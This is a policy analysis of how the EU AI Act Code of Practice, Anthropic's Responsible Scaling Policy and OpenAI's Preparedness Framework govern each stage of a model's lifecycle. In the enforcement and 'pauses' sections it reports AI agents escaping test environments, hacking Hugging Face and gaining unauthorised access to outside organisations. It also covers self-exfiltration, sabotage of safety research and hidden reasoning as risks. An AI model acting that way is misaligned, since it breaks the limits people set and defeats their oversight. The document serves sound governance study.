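The quality standards do apply here. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the relevant criminals or attackers could. They also need enough time, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

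Companies don't need outside testers for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an accepted reference model. Such a model scores no higher on light benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company doesn't foresee it causing harm in a materially different way.

The company must complete a full assessment before release. It must complete another whenever something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, and generally every six months for its most capable models. The Code sets no fixed date for any full assessment before release.

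### The decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories may continue to develop a model, release it or use it only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. The chapter's glossary includes the signatory's own use in its definition of "use". Taken literally, the condition therefore applies to training and internal deployment as well as release.

To make this decision, a company divides each main risk into measurable tiers, based mostly on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. The company then adds a safety margin to allow for testing errors, later gains in capability and safeguards that people might get around.

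The Code fixes a date for this decision only at release. Suppose a company finishes post-training in March, gives the model to its engineers in April and releases it in September. Measure 4.2 requires the company to determine before April that the risks are acceptable. That determination has to draw on the risk identification and analysis of a full assessment, but the company doesn't have to complete one until September. The lighter tests might not happen in April either, since the company chooses its own trigger points.

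One way to resolve this is to read the chapter as requiring something close to a full assessment before internal use. The chapter's recital on interpretation supports that reading because it gives particular weight to the purpose of managing systemic risk. A company might reply that assessments should be proportionate and that it need not repeat earlier work that is still valid. The stricter reading fits the wording better, but it relies on companies to choose sensible trigger points.

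Measure 4.2 also applies if the company can foresee that risks will soon become unacceptable. The company must then take appropriate steps to keep them acceptable before proceeding. The specific steps are to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. They do not include pausing a training run, although the measure covers development.

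### Monitoring, reports and incidents after release

Post-market monitoring runs from a model's release until the company withdraws it from the market. Suggested methods include collecting complaints, paying outsiders to find flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Companies must also give independent researchers free access to the model's most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

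In the Model Report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgement. The company must update the report if this explanation no longer holds, for example because of further post-training, new tools, a different pattern of use or an incident involving a similar model. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must complete a full assessment and the new report before it makes the change available on the market. If the company keeps the changed version internal, it only has to complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time".

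The most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is less than a month from release. Reports must also outline the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. They must describe how the company uses the model to build or test other models, since this use would otherwise be hard for outsiders to see.

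For serious incidents, the deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
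| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Commitment 9 covers the entire lifecycle, so it also applies to incidents during testing. Near misses have no reporting deadline, but they can trigger an update to the Model Report.

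### Security and published weights

Security has the clearest end point in the Code. Signatories must protect a model until they securely delete its weights or anyone can download them. Until then, they must keep a register of every place where they store the weights, encrypt them, limit who can reach them and run models in isolated environments, or use other measures that achieve the same aims. This protection must at least be suitable against a group of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million, and against insiders, including AI models that might try to copy themselves.

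If a company takes a model off the market and keeps the weights, post-market monitoring ends, but the security duties continue for as long as the weights exist. The chapter does not require the company to delete the weights or to assess the risks of storing them for years.

Publishing the weights ends the security duties because there is nothing left to steal. Other duties, including monitoring and incident reporting, continue but are much less useful. The company can't watch how people use copies on their own machines, and a recall wouldn't remove those copies. If the company takes down its download page, it has arguably retired the model from the market while thousands of people still use it. The decision before release is therefore the last one that can prevent much harm. The Code's examples of safeguards include holding the weights back at first and widening access in stages.

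A developer's security duties can also end because of another company's release. The Code exempts a model from its security measures if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public, so a developer may stop applying them once a rival publishes the weights of a stronger model. This is reasonable for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead. The exemption is less convincing for a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at one dangerous task, and the Code does not specify how to compare capabilities in such a case.

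### A run of 5×10^25 operations

Suppose a company that has never trained a model this large plans a run of 5×10^25 operations, spread evenly over 100 days. That is 5×10^23 a day, so the run passes 10^25 operations on day 20. The company releases the model in the EU on day 250 and releases a more capable version on day 400.

The first deadline, for notifying the Commission, can fall before the training run begins. Article 52 gives a company two weeks to notify, starting when its model meets the compute threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met". A company has to reserve chips well before a large run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. The Commission expects the company to estimate this amount before the run begins and to notify if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

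If the company settles its compute budget on day −30, it must notify the Commission by day −16, and its framework is due four weeks later, on day 12. If it makes its estimate only on day −1, the notification is due by day 13 and the framework by day 41. If it didn't expect to cross the threshold, the notification period would start on day 20 and end on day 34, but a company couldn't credibly claim this about a planned run five times the threshold.

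The table assumes that the company settles its budget on day −30 and uses all the time it has. It also assumes no public holidays, so five business days count as seven days.

| Day | What is due or happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | The company estimates its compute | guidelines |
| −16 | Last day to notify the Commission, with the estimate (5.0×10^25) and the method behind it | Article 52 |
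| 0 | Pretraining and the lifecycle begin | guidelines |
| 12 | Last day to confirm the framework | Measure 1.1 |
| 19 | Last day to give the AI Office access to the framework | Measure 1.4 |
| 20 | The run passes 10^25 operations and the presumption of systemic risk applies | Article 51 |
| 20 to 250 | Lighter evaluations at the company's own trigger points | Measure 1.2 |
| about 222 | Latest sensible start for the final tests, if they take 20 business days | Appendix 3.4 |
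| 250 | Release, after a full assessment and a decision to proceed; Model Report due; monitoring begins | Measures 1.2, 3.5, 4.2 and 7.7 |
| 271 | Last day for the full Model Report, if the company sent an interim one and the AI Office trusts its good faith | Measure 7.7 |
| 399 | Last day to complete the assessment and report for the new version | Measure 7.6 |
| 406 | Last day to give the AI Office access to the new report | Measure 7.7 |
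| about 582 | Next six-monthly report | Measure 7.6 |
| 615 | First yearly review of the framework | Measure 1.3 |

The framework must also be ready two weeks before release, here day 236. That deadline matters only if the company notifies the Commission late or releases the model soon after training. Without the new version, the first six-monthly report would have been due around day 433. A bug fix on day 400 would not have required a full assessment, as long as the company's reasons for accepting the risks still held.

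The lifecycle starts on day 0 under the Commission's guidelines, but the extra duties apply only once a model qualifies as having systemic risk, which is day 20 judging by compute alone. This leaves some doubt about whether those duties cover the first 20 days, although little is likely to go wrong with a model that is at most one fifth trained. The longer gap is from day 20 to day 250, when the company must run tests but neither the Act nor the Code sets a date for any of them.

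An incident would add reporting deadlines. If the company learned on day 300 that its model had been involved in a serious cyberattack, its first report would be due by day 305 and an update by day 333.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Although enforcement began on 2 August 2026, providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

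The AI Office can request information, evaluate and restrict models, require safeguards, have a provider withdraw or recall a model, and fine providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice", to be followed by the formal powers if talks are not enough. Most of the stronger powers apply to a model that is already on the market. The Commission's list does not include stopping a training run, though an order to add safeguards might have that effect.

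Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission sent its first requests for information in August to only some developers of the most advanced models because it was already in close contact with others. The questions cover protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor the use of released models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that does not answer gets a second request and can then be fined.

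The Commission's tone hardened after two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

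In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. One topic is whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

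All the reported uses of the powers so far are requests for information. The Office may struggle to do much more at its current size. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain study that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has help from a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a confidential whistleblower channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

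### Research before release

The investigation raises the question of whether the Act applies to a model before release. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that this exclusion puts testing outside the Act's scope. According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents.

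The wording of the definition supports the lawyers' position. If a model under development is not yet a general-purpose AI model, no duty for such models can apply to it. The definition of a provider also supports their position, because it covers companies that develop a model *and* place it on the market.

Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with this reading. Article 52 requires notification as soon as the company knows that a model will reach the threshold, which, according to a recital, can happen before training ends. The company in the example would have to notify the Commission almost nine months before its model legally existed. The recitals also call for measures along the "entire model's lifecycle", which would mean little if the lifecycle began at release.

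A compromise is to apply the exclusion only to models that never reach the market. A company would then have duties from the start for a model it trains for sale, but none for a purely experimental one. This reading reconciles both provisions, but a company could say it had not yet decided whether to release a model. A powerful model kept for internal use might also fall outside the Act altogether.

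The guidelines quote the exclusion when they define a general-purpose model, but their section on the lifecycle does not address it. Their broad definition of a model narrows the problem. The Commission regards a new version of a released model as the same model, which is already on the market, so the exclusion should not apply when a company tests the new version. Only a model from a new pretraining run could be excluded. The outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore depend on which models were involved in the incidents.

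Signatories have accepted in the Code that they should manage risks during development and before and after release. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, so the AI Office probably cannot use it to enforce duties that the Act does not contain, though only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

### Coverage of the ten stages

The levels below cover only the Safety and Security chapter, so they exclude the compute estimate and the notification to the Commission. They are based on an ordinary reading of Measure 4.2. If only gates with a fixed date counted, pretraining and post-training would drop to "assessed", and internal deployment would drop to "mentioned" because a company does not have to choose staff access as a trigger point.

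| Stage | Coverage level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | mentioned | forecasts of more dangerous models and plans for the next six months, but no assessment of a planned run |
| Data preparation | mentioned | filtering is an optional safeguard; a check for tampering serves security only |
| Pretraining | gated | development may proceed only if the risks are acceptable; no fixed date for the decision |
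| Post-training | gated | same rule as for pretraining |
| Testing | assessed | full assessment before release, normally with outside evaluators |
| Internal deployment | gated | "use" includes the company's own use; no fixed date for the decision |
| External deployment | gated | no release without a full assessment and a decision that the risks are acceptable |
| Operation | gated | monitoring and regular reassessment; the company must restrict or withdraw the model if necessary |
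| Modification | gated | full assessment before the release of any change that undermines the earlier decision |
| Retirement | mentioned | monitoring ends and security continues until deletion or publication, but the company assesses nothing |

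## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The early versions required a test after enough extra training, and a bad result could halt the work. Since February 2026, the policy has mainly required the company to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It no longer has a general rule that Anthropic must decide before a release whether a model's risks are acceptable, but the company must still do so before an EU release because it has signed the Code.

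### Version 1.0: tests during training

Version 1.0 required Anthropic to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It also required testing every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without another pretraining run.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) uses performance to define effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A model has K times the effective compute of an older model if the older model would have needed K times its training compute to perform as well.

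Suppose the last model Anthropic tested took 10^25 operations to train. Researchers then find a method that gets twice as much out of each operation, and they start a run of 6×10^25 operations. The finished model will have 2 × 6 = 12 times the effective compute of the old one. A test is due at four times, which the run reaches a third of the way through, after 2×10^25 operations. The next fourfold rise would come at 16 times, which this run never reaches. The finished model therefore has three times the effective compute of the tested checkpoint, and of these two triggers only the three-month rule would require another test.

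Version 1.0 included a buffer to cover the gaps between tests. The tests were meant to show that a model would need at least six times as much effective compute to develop dangerous abilities. Since the next test came when effective compute had grown four times, a model that passed should not have become dangerous before then.

Anthropic found these rules hard to follow. In a review of the first year, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal, but concluded that its testers had to rush to meet the three-month interval. It also dropped the sixfold figure, because nobody could yet predict so precisely how close a model was to becoming dangerous.

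### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: two standards and a pause

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the trigger of a fourfold rise in effective compute and lengthened the calendar trigger to six months. A model that met either trigger counted as "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. The two triggers were probably met about equally often. Version 2.2 estimates that growth in computation (4.2 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times a year) together multiplied effective compute by about 12 a year, so a fourfold rise took just under seven months.

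Version 2.0 also changed the meaning of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which had previously described both models and their safeguards. A level now described only the safeguards, and capability thresholds determined which level a model needed. By version 2.2, the policy had four of these thresholds. ASL-2, the baseline, should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 should protect the weights from criminal gangs and most other non-state attackers, and withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

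| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | substantially helps a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 for both, still to be defined |
| AI R&D-4 | can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
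| AI R&D-5 | dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute | at least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

Each level had a deployment standard and a security standard, which applied to different parts of a model's life. The deployment standard covered use by employees as well as customers. The security standard covered the weights from development onwards, including training and storage. A model could need a higher level of one standard but not the other, as with the AI R&D-4 capability threshold.

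In a full assessment, Anthropic worked out how people might misuse the model and tested a version without its usual refusals. It then forecast how much the results would improve with further training. It aimed to finish within about a month of the trigger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds. If the company could not show that it was, it had to act as though the model had crossed them.

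The strictest rules applied if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic did not have. The company could first try interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If these failed, it would replace the deployed model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also monitor its pretraining runs. If a model in training reached the restricted model's effective compute, Anthropic would pause training until ASL-3 security was in place. Training could resume before the deployment safeguards were ready, since nobody outside the company would be using the model yet.

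This was a real condition on pretraining, but Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower the required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

### Version 3.0: a report on the whole company

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced assessments of single models with Risk Reports, which describe the models' abilities, safeguards and remaining risk. Anthropic (2025) had piloted the format on Claude Opus 4. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic calls public but "not hard commitments". One goal was for Anthropic to be at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to do so. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met this goal in October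 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target.

AI Safety Levels now describe only the safeguards already in place. For future models, Anthropic prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue, because it found lists of specific controls too rigid.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets the following duties to report.

| Event | Duty | Timing |
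|---|---|---|
| Time passes | Risk Report | every three to six months |
| Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has analysed in public | analysis of that model | at release |
| Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than all those it has analysed in public | analysis of that model | within 30 days of the determination |
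| A Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and is significantly redacted | full external review | reviewers get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body, asks for a review | external review, public or private | no set time |

A Risk Report covers every model in public use on a chosen coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this condition automatically. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research.

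For internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model's risks are significantly greater, not when the model is first used. The policy sets no deadline for that determination. If engineers start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes the determination on 1 May, the analysis is due by 31 May, three months after use began. The next Risk Report must review the decision to deploy the model internally, but this review comes after Anthropic has made the decision.

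Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had a broader test for internal models, which counted significant extra risks of any kind on the policy's list, including chemical and biological weapons. By version 3.4, an internal model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but otherwise ordinary would not need a report until its release. The narrower rule makes some sense because most weapons scenarios involve many users, but it does little about theft or about employees and contractors who can use a model without its filters.

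The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide on "any downstream deployment or development plans". The board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers already pose similar risks.

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months:

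- *Version 3.1* (2 April) clarified the automated research threshold and confirmed that Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it.
- *Version 3.2* (29 April) let the trust request external reviews and gave it approval over the choice of reviewers.
- *Version 3.3* (26 May) rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and changed the rules for analyses outside the schedule.
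- *Version 3.4* (8 July) introduced the coverage date, changed the automated research threshold again, and limited guaranteed access to the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees.

No later version has appeared. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

### What the Risk Reports examine

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the company's activities as a whole, but most of it concerns Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic deployed this model internally before releasing it, as it had done with its other frontier models. Staff used it for research, model training, security and safeguards, and it sometimes ran without a human operator. The report treats internal deployment as a source of danger in its own right, and considers whether such a model could sabotage safety research, hide weaknesses in code or poison the training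 data of its successors. It also covers misuse after release.

The company rated the risk from automated research very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report with access to non-public material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published it in May with an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

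The second report, published on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July, covered internal use in more detail. It described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. A framework that imposes duties only at release would not cover such models. On a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi.

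Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has sections on a review before internal deployment and on monitoring during training and testing, neither of which the policy requires. thezvi lists several training mistakes that the report disclosed. In one, Anthropic let the grading process affect the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run.

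*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests were off, unnoticed, for eleven months in conversations with contractors, affecting about 133 million exchanges. A check at release could easily have missed this because the contractors weren't using the public product. A company-wide report revealed the failure only afterwards.

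### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic has found the automated research threshold the hardest to define. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has become twice as fast for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Twice as fast means two years' normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). The trend must also look likely to accelerate further. Steady progress does not count, even if it would have slowed down without AI.

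Anthropic added this last condition a week before the August report's coverage date. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The call was close: METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed", according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

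On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as saying it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, it had said that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true because version 3.4 allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects.

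Under version 2.2, crossing the comparable threshold, AI R&D-5, called for at least ASL-4 security. Crossing the version 3.4 threshold activates plans for Anthropic to log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for threats, carry out ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment systematically. Anthropic does not have to complete any of these plans before its next training run or release.

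It is less clear whether external review is now compulsory. The requirement applies to reports that cover a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has not said that any existing model is one. However, its plans for this threshold include external review of Risk Reports. The next report, due by 14 February 2027, will show whether Anthropic treats external review as compulsory.

### The dispute over the pause

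The main complaint against version 3 is that it dropped a commitment to pause at a defined point, and the texts support this. Version 2.2 says that Anthropic "will pause training" under stated conditions. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match their safeguards. Neither commitment applies if even one competitor with such a model cannot make that argument.

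Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. First, a developer that stops alone may make matters worse, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore now presents some safeguards, such as protection against the most capable states, as recommendations for the whole industry. Second, the thresholds were difficult to apply. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

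If thresholds are ambiguous, a company can replace them with a broader judgement and still refuse to proceed until someone has made that judgement. The Code works roughly this way, since each company defines its own risk tiers but may continue only if it finds the risk acceptable. Only the argument about competitors is a reason to give up the pause itself, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears had not yet arisen when it gave up the commitment. Version 2.2 had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions.

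GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, is cautiously sympathetic. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. GovAI values the added transparency, though much of it still relies on self-reporting, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. thezvi is more critical of the repeated changes to thresholds. The original idea was to agree in advance how the company would respond if something happened, and that loses much of its point if the company can rewrite the condition as the event approaches.

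Reporting on a calendar has advantages over a gate tied to one model. It covers changes too small to trigger a review individually and models that will never reach a release gate. It also lets the company examine how several models and safeguards work together. Its weakness is delay. If Anthropic had deployed a model internally on 16 July 2026, the day after the coverage date for the August report, the model might not have appeared in a Risk Report until 14 February 2027, seven months later. The 30-day rule would shorten this only if Anthropic judged the model significantly riskier than its predecessors. An unfavourable report also has no automatic effect. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but the policy does not set out what happens if they don't.

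In practice, Anthropic still tests individual models and sometimes stops work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports pre-release tests under the policy. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic paused the riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built better monitoring. Version 3.4 of the policy allows such a pause but doesn't require one, so outsiders could not have cited a commitment if Anthropic had continued training.

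### Coverage of the ten stages

Version 3.4 doesn't gate any stage in ordinary circumstances. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions. A generous reader could count this as a gate on release, but the levels below exclude it because the policy never says which decisions are relevant. They also exclude the two commitments to delay that depend on competitors.

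| Stage | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 | Reason for the current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | mentioned | mentioned | the research threshold allows for expected progress, but no planned run needs an assessment |
| Data preparation | absent | mentioned | Anthropic plans to check logs for training data that conflicts with its published principles |
| Pretraining | gated | mentioned | no required test or general pause during a run |
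| Post-training | assessed | mentioned | the six-month trigger for accumulated improvements has gone |
| Testing | assessed | assessed | Risk Reports must include test results for each model they cover |
| Internal deployment | gated | assessed | analysis of significantly riskier models, possibly long after first use |
| External deployment | gated | assessed | analysis at release for significantly more capable models |
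| Operation | gated | assessed | a report on all public models every three to six months |
| Modification | assessed | assessed | a significantly more capable version needs an analysis at release; smaller changes wait for the next report |
| Retirement | mentioned | absent | reports cover only deployed models, and the earlier provision for deleting weights has gone |

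## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its rules for training

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, still requires development to halt if a model in training becomes dangerous enough. Anthropic dropped a rule of this kind in February 2026. Until August 2026, OpenAI had not reported a model that its rule might apply to. The rest of version 2 is mainly about deployment. OpenAI has since become much stricter about training, but it has described the new practices in posts on its website and does not seem to have added them to the framework yet.

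### High and Critical capabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, hack, and speed up AI research. A model reaches the *High* threshold in one of these areas if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the *Critical* threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. For example, a model with High capability in hacking can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, while one with Critical capability can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

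| Level and ability | During development | Before internal deployment | Before external deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | security controls | nothing specific | safeguards against misuse |
| High, hacking | security controls | safeguards against misaligned behaviour, if the deployment is large | safeguards against misuse |
| High, AI research | security controls | nothing specific | nothing specific |
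| Critical, any of the three | halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | safeguards already in place | safeguards already in place |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls, which mostly address theft and break-ins, while a model with High capability is in training. It requires safeguards on what the model itself might do only from deployment. A model with Critical capability needs both during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

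The gap is oddest for AI research, where a model counts as High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a model does its work inside the company, yet the table of thresholds requires only security controls. OpenAI does list a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" if a High model can also carry out long sequences of actions without direction.

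### What starts an assessment

Version 2 governs deployments, so a training run does not fall under it automatically. It gives four examples of deployments that need an assessment:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- any agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees will use it
- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it or publishing its weights
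- a small update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

Before such a deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends a Capabilities Report with the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside specialists. A Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. According to OpenAI's announcement of version 2, the group reviews both reports and recommends whether to deploy. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

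A model in training goes through this process only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI then picks "an appropriate checkpoint" to assess. The halt rule therefore depends on an accurate forecast, because if OpenAI doesn't expect a model to become Critical, the testing rules don't require an assessment until OpenAI wants to deploy the model.

The 2023 draft called for an evaluation at every doubling of effective compute during training, so it did not depend on forecasts in this way. It also had one threshold for deployment and another for further training, as *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* noted with approval. For a run that ends with 12 times the effective compute of the last tested model, the draft would have required tests at two, four and eight times, whereas Anthropic's fourfold rule required only one. More frequent tests make it less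 likely that an ability will emerge unnoticed.

The introduction to version 2 suggests why OpenAI moved away from the doubling rule. Advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before, and OpenAI was releasing better models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up. This is a fair argument against relying on compute alone. But OpenAI could have replaced the rule with tests at set points in post-training, rather than tying testing to deployment.

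### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to address the EU Code and California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that the new document applies parts of it to specific legal duties.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, and includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks. The top two of its three hacking tiers closely follow the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

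The Preparedness Framework covers internal use only narrowly. Its assessment process applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The framework could therefore cover an internal model that might disable its own monitoring, though it does not specify which cases count. It would cover an internal model that could help an employee make a weapon only after the model's release.

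The section on timing is weaker still. Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development. The word "may" allows OpenAI to assess a model during training but doesn't require it, so OpenAI could run no tests before release and still comply with the sentence. OpenAI also "may from time to time" carry out lighter evaluations. Its two examples of trigger points are the release of an updated model and a reason to think that a model's risks have changed. Neither is a point in training, although the Code suggests training compute and stages of development as possible triggers.

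More charitably, "may" could reflect only how much the timing varies from model to model. OpenAI also presents the document as a public summary of its framework for the EU, so the version that the AI Office sees may be more precise, though outsiders can see only the summary. As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI has to run lighter evaluations along the whole lifecycle, however it words the summary.

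The document is more definite about what happens after an assessment. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development, internal use and deployment. If the risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without more safeguards. The document doesn't commit OpenAI to stop developing such a model or using it internally, so the Preparedness Framework and the Code govern those decisions.

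### The pauses of summer 2026

According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in July 2026 was a research model the company did not plan to release (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

The testing rules in version 2 barely cover such a model, because it was not planned for release and an evaluation is not a deployment. Based on tests it ran after the incident, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented it. This suggests that OpenAI had adequate safeguards, and that part of the problem was that it applied them only at a later stage of the lifecycle.

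At about the same time, a model trained for long tasks failed during a trial by OpenAI employees in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access.

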